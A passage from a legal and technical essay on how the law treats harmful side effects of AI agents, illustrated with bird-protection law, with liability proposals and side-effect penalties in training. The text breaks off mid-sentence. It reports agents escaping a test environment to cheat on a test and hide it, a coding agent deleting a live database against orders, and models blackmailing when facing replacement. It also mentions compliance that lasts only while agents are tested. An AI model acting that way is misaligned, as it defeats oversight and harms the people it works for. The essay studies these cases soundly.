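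A useful check is whether the plan would still have worked without the harm. The mower would have cut the grass just as well with no nest in it, but the cutter could not finish the wall with the nest in the way. An agent that detects the nest in the grass and keeps mowing still destroys it as a side effect, like the foreman who lets a barn fall on swallow chicks, because knowing about the harm doesn't change the result of the check. An agent's "goal" here means only the result it selects its actions to achieve, and the word doesn't imply that the agent has a mind.

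In 2025 the operators of public websites, including Wikipedia's, complained that programs collecting text and images for AI companies were overloading their servers. The overload was a side effect, because collecting the material did not depend on slowing the servers. It was also a diffuse harm, one made up of many effects that are each minor or improbable, since a single request uses almost none of a server's capacity.

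Machine-written bug reports are harder to classify. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had to read large numbers of plausible but worthless AI-generated reports, often sent in the hope of a reward. The sender needs a maintainer to spend time on the report, so taking up that time is a means to the sender's goal. But wasting it is a side effect, because the sender would prefer the report to be correct.

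In July 2025 a coding agent wiped a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. An agent that deletes data to free space or get a program running uses the deletion as a means to that end. But if it mistakes live data for a disposable copy, it is more like a hunter who shoots a woodcock thinking it is a grouse. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of which happened, because a language model can give a convincing account of its conduct that does not match the real cause.

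The most serious cases came from safety tests. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. They were trying to cheat on the test and hide it. Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed three intrusions from environments it had failed to seal because of a misunderstanding. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one Anthropic model had run on 15 systems.

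The agents at OpenAI broke in as a means of passing the test. If the Anthropic model intended its package only for the test's target, any stranger's computer that ran it was more like the grebe behind the duck. But for the companies, all of these intrusions were side effects of testing, and the tests would have worked better without them. The same event can be a means for the agent and a side effect for its deployer, so the law has to specify whether the agent's aim or the deployer's counts.

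### The missing guilty mind

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can charge it with a crime. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that agents can still act in ways that comply with the law or break it. He gives the example of a start-up whose founder leaves market research, product design and the investors' pitch to three unsupervised agents. One might breach a website's terms, another might copy a patented design, and the third might mislead investors. A prosecutor seeking a fraud charge over the pitch would have to look at the founder, who may not have read it.

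Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, and that helping someone else commit a crime generally requires intending to further it. A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute a person's mental state to it. In the United States, a company is responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law requires a senior manager who was acting within his authority. Slabe objects that an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager, so an intrusion that would have been a series of crimes if a person had done it may not be a crime.

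Prosecutors can still ask whether the people behind the agent were reckless, meaning they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Just Security discusses an Indiana case over a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire and killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known about the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

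Warnings make a conviction much more likely. In California, Marjorie Knoller was convicted of murder after her two large dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals in about 30 earlier incidents, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. The state's supreme court held that the murder charge required her to have known that her conduct endangered human life. An AI company whose agent escaped last month without causing harm is in a worse legal position than one that has never seen an escape, just as Dale Walker was after wildlife agents had shown him the birds in his exhaust pipes.

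Strict-liability offences mostly avoid this difficulty, because a company that sends a mower into a field has mown the field whether a person or a program steers. Managers may be liable too. Slabe cites the Supreme Court case about the president of a food chain, which the Second Circuit relied on in *FMC*, and an earlier one from 1943. In both, the Court upheld a senior officer's conviction without requiring proof that he had committed the violation or known about it, though an officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act's misdemeanour is a regulatory offence of the same kind.

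### Who is guilty of destroying a mown nest

Suppose the landscaping company's agent decides to mow an old hayfield in June and kills a brood of bobolinks, songbirds that nest on the ground. Under the broad reading, the company is guilty of a misdemeanour because it killed protected birds without a permit. Its ignorance doesn't matter, nor does the agent's part in choosing the date. If the court follows *Corbin Farm*, the mowing counts as one offence however many chicks die.

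The agent's developer is harder to prosecute because it did not do the mowing. But the *Corbin Farm* prosecutors charged the man who had advised on the pesticide as well as the farmer and the pilot. A developer whose software chose the mowing date played a similar role. The prosecutor would still have to prove that this role was a proximate cause of the deaths, and the developer could argue that the company was free to change the date.

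Under the foreseeability reading, the company is guilty only if a reasonable person would have expected the deaths. Anyone who cuts hay for a living should probably expect nests in June, but a company that usually mows office lawns might claim that, like Walker before his first warning, it had no reason to expect them. If the agent's cameras had logged nests in the same field the week before, though, a prosecutor could argue that the company should have known, even if nobody had read the log.

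The foreseeability reading has a gap when the developer knows more than the deployer. Suppose that one mowing in a hundred destroys a nest. A company that mows five fields a year can expect one accident in twenty years, while a developer whose agent mows 20,000 fields for its customers can expect 200 accidents a year. The deployer did the act, but only the developer foresaw the result. If the developer warned its customers by letter, that would largely close the gap, as the government's letters to Kansas oil companies did, but a developer that fears liability may not want to write one.

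Under the narrow reading, nobody is guilty of killing the bobolinks, even if the company's manager watched the nest on a screen as the mower approached. If the manager instead told the agent to clear nests off the barn, the company would be guilty because a person aimed the machine at the nests.

The ivy cutter is the difficult case because nobody told the agent to touch the nest, but it removed the nest as a step towards clearing the wall. If a human employee had done this, a court could have treated his aim as the company's, but here no human aimed to remove the nest. A court might hold that the agent's action was plainly directed at the nest and that no mental element is necessary. It might instead follow the Fifth Circuit in requiring an act done "directly and intentionally", and find that no person did one. The missing guilty mind would then be a problem even for a strict-liability offence,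 because the narrow reading makes an aim part of the prohibited act. Under that reading, the company could lawfully remove a nest through an agent when it could not lawfully do so through an employee.

The table shows the company's criminal liability in each case.

| What the agent does | Broad reading | Foreseeability reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mows over a nest that nobody could have expected | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
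| Mows over a nest after warnings about nests in the field | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Knocks down a nest, unprompted, to finish another job | Guilty | Guilty if the company should have expected it | Unclear |
| Removes nests on a manager's orders | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Civil liability would add little in any of these cases. Private people cannot sue under the Act, and nobody owns a wild bobolink, so a neighbour who enjoyed watching the birds has no obvious claim for damages. The customer, however, could sue if the agent tore out her hedge. This difference matters for the proposals below, because a civil rule can help the owner of a wiped database or an overloaded server but does little about harm with no human victim.

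### Borrowed intentions

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), proposes that courts stop looking for an AI agent's intentions and judge it by objective standards. The law already does this with people. It sometimes treats a person as having intended something, whatever he was thinking, and sometimes compares his conduct with that of a reasonable person. Under the proposal, responsibility always falls on the people and companies that design, deploy or host the AI.

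Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require the people who build and run the program to act reasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter rule, such as strict liability, that rule would apply to AI. They also hold that people should not get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Under that principle, the company in the ivy case would answer for the agent as it would for the worker, which would close the loophole.

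The principle fits the mown field less well. If the law presumes that the agent intended every foreseeable result, it presumes that the agent meant to kill the bobolinks. The narrow reading then becomes the foreseeability reading for machines, and a human driver could lawfully mow a field that the agent could not. The presumption is also broader than the tort rule Ayres and Balkin cite in support, which applies to an actor who knows a consequence is certain or substantially certain. The foreman at the barn would meet that test, but a company that merely should have expected nests would not.

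Criminal punishment raises a more serious objection. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law usually asks what a person actually had in mind because doing so protects human liberty and avoids discouraging innocent conduct, and that a program has no liberty to protect. That is true of the program, but the defendant would be a person or a company. If a court convicted a manager of a crime that requires purpose because he had chosen his software carelessly, it would be punishing carelessness as if it were purpose. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal only for defamation and copyright, where most cases are civil and the usual result is a payment, and it is much more convincing there.

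*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) is more selective. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and would then attribute that conduct to people without making the system a legal person. A court could use such an approach to find that the ivy cutter's action was aimed at the nest and the mower's was not. That would preserve the difference between a means and a side effect, but the court would need evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

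### Payment without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a civil rule that does not depend on anyone's intention. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Like people who do those things, a developer would have to pay for injuries however careful it had been. The Second Circuit compared FMC's pond to the same class of abnormally dangerous activities.

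His main argument is that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he had been speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had done the standard safety tests, but not whether it should have released the system at all. Where nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, following standard practice may not be enough.

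Some disasters would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts, so the threat of ordinary damages cannot deter them. Weil would therefore also let courts award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when a small harm shows that a much larger one could easily have happened. His example is an agent that recruits patients for a drug trial by manipulating them when honest recruitment fails. If there were 1,000 such warnings for every disaster, the payments could cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than insurance could, but he thinks the threat would probably be too weak if there were only ten.

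Ketan Ramakrishnan, another Yale law professor, defends negligence as the main civil rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and he thinks almost every court would refuse to apply it. The example is persuasive against a rule that covers all misuse, but weaker against liability for what an agent does by itself, such as wiping a database, because no other person's crime contributes to that loss.

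Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that AI activities differ too much for one rule, because an AI treadmill is less dangerous than a demolition robot. Weil can reply that he is writing about frontier systems. But a company could use a frontier model to steer a mower, and that mower may be no more dangerous than one with a human driver. Weil would limit liability to foreseeable harms that come from what makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If the danger is that developers cannot predict what their systems will do, liability seems to cover an agent that deletes a database against instructions, but not one that hits a sprinkler while mowing a field as instructed.

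Ramakrishnan also warns that any threat of civil liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their systems. The wind companies faced the same problem when prosecutors charged them over carcasses the companies had found themselves. The objection to liability applies to negligence as well as strict liability, and Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

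Neither rule does much about diffuse harm. A website that pays slightly more for its servers because of a thousand crawlers would have to work out how much each one added to its bill, and each might owe less than the cost of a lawyer's letter. Weil concedes that liability deals poorly with structural harms and with long, complicated chains of causes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he nevertheless rejects the view that civil liability should only fill gaps until regulators act, because liability directly addresses the risks that developers create for others.

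### The agent as an employee

A company is civilly liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the company was not careless. Some scholars would extend this rule to AI agents, and Mihailis Diamantis would do so in criminal law as well. According to Slabe, he would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does, and would infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Under the narrow reading, this would make the company liable in the ivy case only if the agent had repeatedly knocked down nests.

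The limits of the employment rule also leave some harms uncovered. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that is buying party supplies online and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. An employer is normally not liable for what an employee does on business of his own, so the victim might have no claim under this rule. The developer would also not be liable under it for a model that someone else has downloaded and runs, because the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf. The rule may not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face either. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the test it had set them, but American criminal law also requires a benefit to the company, and OpenAI gained nothing from a test that its agents had cheated on.

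It is also unclear whether software can legally be an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program is not a person and cannot agree to anything. Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems, such as how much authority an agent has when a user tells it to make $1 million on a shopping website without saying how. He doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

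Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, go further and argue against applying agency law directly to software. They use it instead as a list of harms to prevent through engineering. Much of what an agent does online passes through interfaces that other companies control and that can block its requests. A database that rejects delete commands from an agent protects the customer better than a lawsuit would. This is good advice for databases and servers, but it leaves open who pays when the interface lets the command through. It also doesn't help when a mower destroys a nest, because there is no interface between them to block the action.

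### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new criminal offence for AI companies that does not depend on the agent's state of mind. He rejects Diamantis's approach partly because it ignores the quality of a company's safeguards. He models the offence on a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

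This resembles the reasonable-care defence that the Tenth Circuit left out of its test for bird deaths, except that the company has to prove it took care. Slabe thinks this burden is fair because the company has the evidence. He rejects strict criminal liability for serious AI harm because he thinks convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and discourage useful work.

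Weil's argument about best practice is the strongest objection to the defence. A company that takes the same inadequate precautions as the rest of its industry can cause great harm and still be acquitted. Under the offence, the company would at least have to defend those precautions in public, and Slabe wants to change how the industry treats risk, not to increase the number of prosecutions. Hugging Face had a possible civil claim over the intrusion but chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage, so no court has examined whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

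The offence would not cover the bobolink deaths, because the landscaping company did not develop the agent, the developer did not send it into the field, and one brood of chicks would fall below any plausible threshold. A legislature could also cover deployers and apply the threshold to the total harm from all copies of an agent over a year. That would bring in the crawlers and perhaps the mowers, but someone would have to count the destroyed nests.

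## How a law-following agent should treat harms it can foresee

Fines and damages are imposed only after a nest has been destroyed. A developer could instead build the agent to refuse illegal work, even when its deployer orders it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for this. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act is a hard test of the proposal because the agent needs some way to decide what the Act forbids, and the courts have given three different answers.

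### Agents and henchmen

The proposal concerns agents that can do whatever a person can do at a computer, such as booking a landscaping company's machines. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user. A henchman can still appear law-abiding. An earlier draft of *Law-Following AI* (2025) compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be worse for him than a late delivery. People obey the law partly out of respect for it, and an agent without that respect may break it more readily than they would.

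The proposal models the law-following agent on an employee. Under American agency law, a worker must obey his employer's lawful instructions but has no duty to obey unlawful ones, and an order does not excuse him for breaking the law. Corporations face a similar limit, since states charter them only for lawful purposes and can dissolve those that keep breaking the law.

One obstacle is that software has no legal duties. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) remarks that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it. He and his co-authors would make agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights. They would also require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it in high-stakes settings such as government. They are unsure whether private companies should face the same requirement, so a landscaping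 company might remain free to use an agent that would break the law for it.

### Which laws and whose judgement

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they think a duty to obey every law could be too burdensome. An agent's refusal to commit murder matters far more than its refusal to jaywalk. It is unclear where the Migratory Bird Treaty Act falls between the two, because it is a criminal statute, but a misdemeanour about birds is hardly central to criminal law.

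They also hesitate over how much legal risk an agent may run. In the earlier draft they wrote that agents "should be permitted to run some amount of legal risk", but in the published article they say only that they are open to the idea. They argue against demanding perfect obedience because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts, and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

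Many crimes require intent or knowledge, which critics doubt software can have. One reply is that courts could infer these from outward evidence, as they do with people. An agent might count as knowing whatever information its user gave it. Its written reasoning might show what result it expected, although such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Alternatively, the law could stop requiring a mental state for software. An agent would then break the law if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

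For birds, that last test is close to the foreseeability reading. It helps less with the narrow reading, because a court in Texas would still have to decide what the agent was aiming at.

When the law is unsettled, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading of the statute. An agent relying on its own reading might reach an odd conclusion and act on it thousands of times. They sensibly add that the agent may not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, because none of these makes an act legal.

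When circuits disagree, an agent can predict fairly well how a court would rule, because if it knows where a tank or a field is, it can look up the appeals court that covers it. Prediction works badly in California, where the Ninth Circuit has ruled on logging but left open whether the Act covers industrial killing.

### Objections to the proposal

The main published critique is Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). She accepts that the law could impose duties on software without making it a legal person, because Spain and the United Kingdom already treat some investment funds similarly. Her doubts are mostly about whether anyone can build a law-following agent.

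A law-following agent could follow the letter of the law or its spirit. If it follows the letter, it may look for the closest alternative to the forbidden action that the wording allows, and so defeat the rule's purpose. If it follows the spirit, it has to make the moral and social judgements that aligning AI to law was supposed to avoid. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act makes this harder, because judges have disagreed for decades about its spirit.

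Hernandez Delgado also finds no technical reason to think that obedience to law is easier to build into a model than good values. She cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic on 16 leading models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's, every major model took harmful actions, including blackmail, in at least some runs. Explicit prohibitions only partly reduced this behavior. She worries most about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while it is being tested and stops when oversight weakens.

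This is a serious objection to relying on law-following alone, but a weaker reason to reject the idea, because a badly aligned agent would ignore any instruction about birds and developers still need to decide which instruction to give a well-behaved one. Hernandez Delgado herself concludes that regulators should expect agents to break the law occasionally, as the law does with people, and should monitor them after release.

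Evidence on how models treat the law is mixed. In one study she describes, most of eight models refused over 90 percent of 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war. But in *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect websites' bans on automated copying, agents given neutral instructions complied less than 5 percent of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise found that agents tend to prioritize finishing the task over legal limits. A plausible explanation is that a request to attack civilians is obviously unlawful, whereas an agent must look for a ban on copying while doing something else. An occupied nest is much more like the ban on copying, because the agent would have to look for it too.

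Another objection, recorded in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is that automated compliance amounts to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. Rules that officials rarely enforced could suddenly start to matter. This could happen under the broad reading of the bird law, because an agent that obeyed it literally would make no exception for the drivers and homeowners whom prosecutors leave alone.

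### Following the reading the government enforces

An agent needs some policy while the courts disagree. The three policies compared here, and the tests used to compare them, do not come from the literature on law-following AI. The tests are whether a policy would stop ordinary work, whether someone could evade it while appearing to comply, and whether it would survive a change of administration.

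The simplest policy is to follow the reading the government now enforces. Only the government can prosecute under the Act, so it largely determines what happens to a company. The Interior Department publishes its opinions, elected presidents choose the officials who write them, and a human contractor would normally rely on them. An agent that demanded more would impose its developer's view of birds on a customer who had broken no rule that officials recognise. The case for this policy is strongest for an agent working inside the federal government, where presidents can issue binding interpretations of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent there could refuse to follow one.

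This enforcement policy does not paralyze the agent. While the narrow reading prevails, the agent can clear land, mow hay and run oil tanks without considering birds.

The policy is easy to evade, however. A landowner who wants a colony of swallows gone can ask the agent to demolish the shed they nest in without mentioning them. As with the foreman's barn, the agent would not be aiming at the nests. The policy also makes the agent more like a henchman, because the agent considers what officials will punish instead of what is legal. The online discussion *What are the challenges and problems with programming law* makes the general point that an agent should predict whether it will break the law, not just whether it will be caught.

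*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studies agents that recommended a supplier without a required certificate, and sorts their answers into types. In one type, the agent accepts a fine because the company would still "come out ahead". In another, the agent cites a duty to follow regulations but recommends the uncertified supplier anyway. An agent that treats non-enforcement as permission makes the same mistake as the agent that accepts the fine, except that it expects no fine.

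The enforcement policy works worst when the administration changes. Under M-37085 an agent would stop taking care immediately, but the next president's officials might still bring charges over the same deaths. Thousands of agents would also change their conduct on the same day, while human contractors would hear about the memo slowly or not at all. Kolt warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle, and this would be an example. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one trial judge could change the law for every agent in the country, and suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from different districts should hear such disputes first.

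The discussion about programming law also suggests that an agent might predict laws that do not exist yet. For the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, the agent would have to forecast an election and then a Solicitor's opinion. It would be easier to choose conduct that officials of both parties would tolerate.

### Refusing anything that might kill a bird

An agent could instead refuse any act that might kill a protected bird. It would then not have to decide whether "kill" covers only intentional killing. Its conduct would be lawful in every circuit and under every president, and an inspector could check that it followed the rule without reading court opinions. Killing a bird is also irreversible, unlike delaying a job, and a person who disagrees with the refusal can still send a human crew.

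The policy fails the paralysis test because "might" covers any risk, however small. Cars kill birds, so the agent could not send a van across town. According to the discussion of programming law, the surest way never to break the law is to do nothing, but doing nothing can also kill birds. If an agent refused to send a truck to insulate power poles because the truck might hit a sparrow, hawks would still be electrocuted on the poles.

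Refusal is also easy to get around, and it protects birds only if the people who receive it change their plans. A deployer can leave the trees out of the job description, or have the agent plan everything except the cutting and give that to a crew that doesn't know about the nests. The birds then die anyway, without the survey the agent might have arranged.

A rule that an agent must refuse any work it foresees will kill birds would stay the same when the administration changes, but that is because the rule ignores what the Act requires. O'Keefe and colleagues defend law as a guide for agents because democratic institutions make it. That defence does not cover an agent in Houston that refuses work the Fifth Circuit allows.

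A developer might try to fix the policy by having the agent refuse only jobs with more than, say, a 5 percent chance of killing a bird. The van could then drive across town, but the agent would also approve a thousand jobs with a 2 percent chance each, which together would kill about 20 birds on average.

### Taking precautions and reporting the rest

The remaining policy lets the agent go ahead once it has taken reasonable precautions to reduce the foreseeable harm and told the deployer how much harm it still expects. This resembles Director's Order 225, the Fish and Wildlife Service's former enforcement policy. It allows useful work to continue and leaves the decision about the remaining risk to a person who can be held responsible for it. It also addresses a concern that participants at the Cambridge workshop raised, that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from the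 humans behind them.

Requiring an agent to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harms is unlikely to paralyze it, as long as "reasonable" has limits. For example, a driver can be expected to keep to the speed limit, but not to send someone ahead to look for robins.

Evasion is a bigger problem, because the same word can excuse almost anything. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe research showing that jurors judging negligence give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost or effectiveness, and that language models do the same. An agent might therefore decide that a nest survey is unnecessary because few contractors do one. Another proposal at the workshop would call an AI unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than all the people and AIs doing the same work. That standard has the same weakness, since in an industry that never looks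 for nests, an agent that destroyed slightly fewer than its competitors would pass.

Agents and deployers can also evade the requirement to report to the deployer. An agent could bury its forecast in a log, or a deployer could switch the reports off because they might later prove that the deployer knew about the harm. The policy should therefore require the agent to state the expected harm before work begins, to a named person who must respond. The deployer could still approve the work, however much harm the agent predicts.

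The precaution policy works better than the enforcement policy when the administration changes. A company that surveyed its sites under a lenient government would have a good record to show a strict one, though the record would not be a complete defence, as Dale Walker's second conviction showed.

### A thousand sites

Suppose a landscaping company asks an agent to schedule brush clearing at 1,000 sites. At each site, the work has an assumed 2 percent chance of destroying an occupied nest of a protected species, independent of the other sites.

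The chance that a single site goes well is 0.98. The chance that two both go well is 0.98 × 0.98, and for *n* sites it is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the risk at each site, the chance of losing at least one nest is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.02, the chance of losing at least one nest is 49.7 percent for 34 sites and 50.7 percent for 35. For all 1,000 sites, the chance of losing no nests is about one in 600 million. The expected number of losses is *n* × *p*, or 20, and the total would fall between 11 and 29 in about 95 percent of such programmes.

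Now suppose someone walks each site just before the machines arrive and postpones the work wherever she finds an occupied nest, and that this cuts the risk from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

| Sites | Chance of at least one loss, no survey | Expected losses, no survey | Chance of at least one loss, with survey | Expected losses, with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 35 | 50.7% | 0.7 | 6.8% | 0.07 |
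| 347 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 50.1% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 20 | 86.5% | 2 |

The survey saves 18 of the 20 nests, but the company will still probably destroy at least one. To bring that chance below half, it would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.07 percent. The expected number of nests destroyed is the better guide, because an agent that cared only about avoiding any loss would see little difference between the two plans, although one destroys a tenth as many nests.

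The expected number of lost nests is also more robust than the chance of losing any, because it does not depend on the sites being independent. They would not be, since a warm spring or a faulty map could affect hundreds at once. In the extreme case, either every site loses a nest or none does, so the chance of any loss is 2 percent, but the expected number is still 20.

An agent does not always need to look at the whole programme. If each survey costs $100, surveying all 1,000 sites costs $100,000 and saves 18 nests, or about $5,600 a nest. Surveying one site costs $100 and saves an expected 0.018 of a nest, which is the same cost per nest. An agent that weighed costs against expected losses would make the same choice whether it considered one site or all of them.

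But laws and safety rules often use thresholds, and then it matters a great deal whether the agent judges each job separately or the schedule as a whole. If it checks before each of a thousand jobs whether that job will probably destroy a nest, the answer is no every time, yet about twenty nests are lost. Some precautions also require planning the whole schedule. The agent could clear the thickets in winter and leave the gravel car parks for June, which might cost nothing, but it would never find that option by judging one site at a time. A manager who approves the jobs one by one may also never see that the expected total is about twenty nests.

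*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that an action that is harmless when people do it may be harmful at the speed or scale of AI, and that existing law did not anticipate the small decisions of billions of agents. A reader commenting on an earlier post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, observes that people write laws for the technology they have, and asks how well Roman law would work today.

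The agent should count the foreseeable harm from every job in the deployer's plan, including jobs it handles in separate sessions or passes to other agents. Otherwise, splitting the work would hide the total harm. If a thousand companies each use the agent to clear one site, only the agent's developer can add up the bird deaths.

### The same programme in three places

In Texas, the company would probably commit no federal offence by destroying all twenty nests, even if the agent had forecast the loss, because the Fifth Circuit requires an act aimed at birds, and the Interior Department agrees. Under the precaution policy, the agent would still propose surveys and report the expected losses. If the deployer declined the surveys, the agent could go ahead, since it would be following a lawful instruction.

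The same programme in Kansas is much riskier for the company. Interior's current view is the same there, but the Tenth Circuit considers what the defendant could foresee. A defence lawyer would say that a 2 percent risk at any one site makes a loss improbable. A prosecutor would point to the agent's forecast of twenty losses across the programme. In *Moon Lake*, Judge Babcock treated the utility's network as a whole, which favours the prosecutor. The agent's report would then be the best evidence against the company. Switching off the forecast might not help, because the Tenth Circuit also considers what a defendant should have known.

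If the Kansas company refused to pay for surveys, a law-following agent should decline to schedule the clearing for the nesting season. With surveys, about two losses would remain, and their legality would be uncertain. This seems like the kind of limited legal risk that O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent take, provided the deployer has seen the forecast.

Under the *FMC* ruling, destroying any nest with chicks in it is probably a crime in Manhattan, whatever care the company took. M-37085 also makes an exception for the federal district that includes Manhattan. If each site counts as a separate offence, the maximum fines are $300,000 for twenty nests and $30,000 for two. An agent that treated fines as a price would pay for surveys in Manhattan, assuming prosecutors acted, and skip them in Texas.

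Even with surveys, the Manhattan company has an 86.5 percent chance of breaking the law at least once, and it cannot get an ordinary permit for accidental deaths. That legal risk is not small, so the agent should postpone work at the riskier sites until the young birds have left. The precaution policy also needs to say that reporting an expected harm to the deployer is not enough if a binding ruling makes that harm a crime regardless of care.

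Oddly, M-37085's exception covers Manhattan but not Brooklyn, although the same Second Circuit ruling applies to both. An agent that followed the department's enforcement policy would therefore hold off on clearing a lot in Manhattan but clear an identical one in Brooklyn.

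## Training and testing agents to limit side effects

An agent can weigh the cost of a survey against the nests it would save only if its training gives the nests some weight. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the developer writes a reward function that scores what the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to score highly. If a mowing agent's score depends only on how much grass it cuts, a plan that destroys a nest scores as well as one that spares it, or better if sparing the nest takes longer.

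In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The developer could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but it might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. They suggested a general penalty for changing the environment, or a limited "budget" of impact. They expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want.

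### Keeping every state within reach

To turn this idea into a number, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = *r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, and *s′* is a baseline state for comparison. The number β sets how much side effects matter, and *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

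*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *x* of the world. *R*(*s*; *x*), the reachability of *x* from *s*, is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps in the best route, where γ is between 0 and 1, so distant states count as less reachable. If γ is 1, *R* is the probability that the agent can reach *x* at all. Because of the "max", the agent is penalized for making states less reachable but gets no reward for making others more reachable.

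Suppose an agent has to walk from square A to square B, and a vase stands on square M between them. Walking through M takes two steps and breaks the vase. Going around through squares C and D takes three steps. The room has nine possible states, because the agent can be on A, B, C or D with the vase intact, or on any of the five squares with it broken. The agent earns 1 point for reaching B and loses 0.1 for each step, so with no penalty for breaking the vase, it scores 0.8 by walking through M and 0.7 by going around.

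Now suppose γ is 1 and the baseline is the room as it would be if the agent had stood still for that step. The agent can reach all nine states from that baseline. Once the vase breaks, it can no longer reach the four states with an intact vase, so *d* is 4/9, or about 0.44. Going round the vase leaves every state reachable, and the agent will choose it if β is more than 0.225. If there were no way round, the agent would still break the vase unless β were more than 1.8, in which case it would do best to stand still.

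A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. But it reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the simpler penalty did not stop it from pushing the box into a corner, where it could never be retrieved. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer, safe route.

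### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures lost opportunities in terms of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of extra reward functions, which they called auxiliary, and penalised any action that changed how well the agent could do on them:

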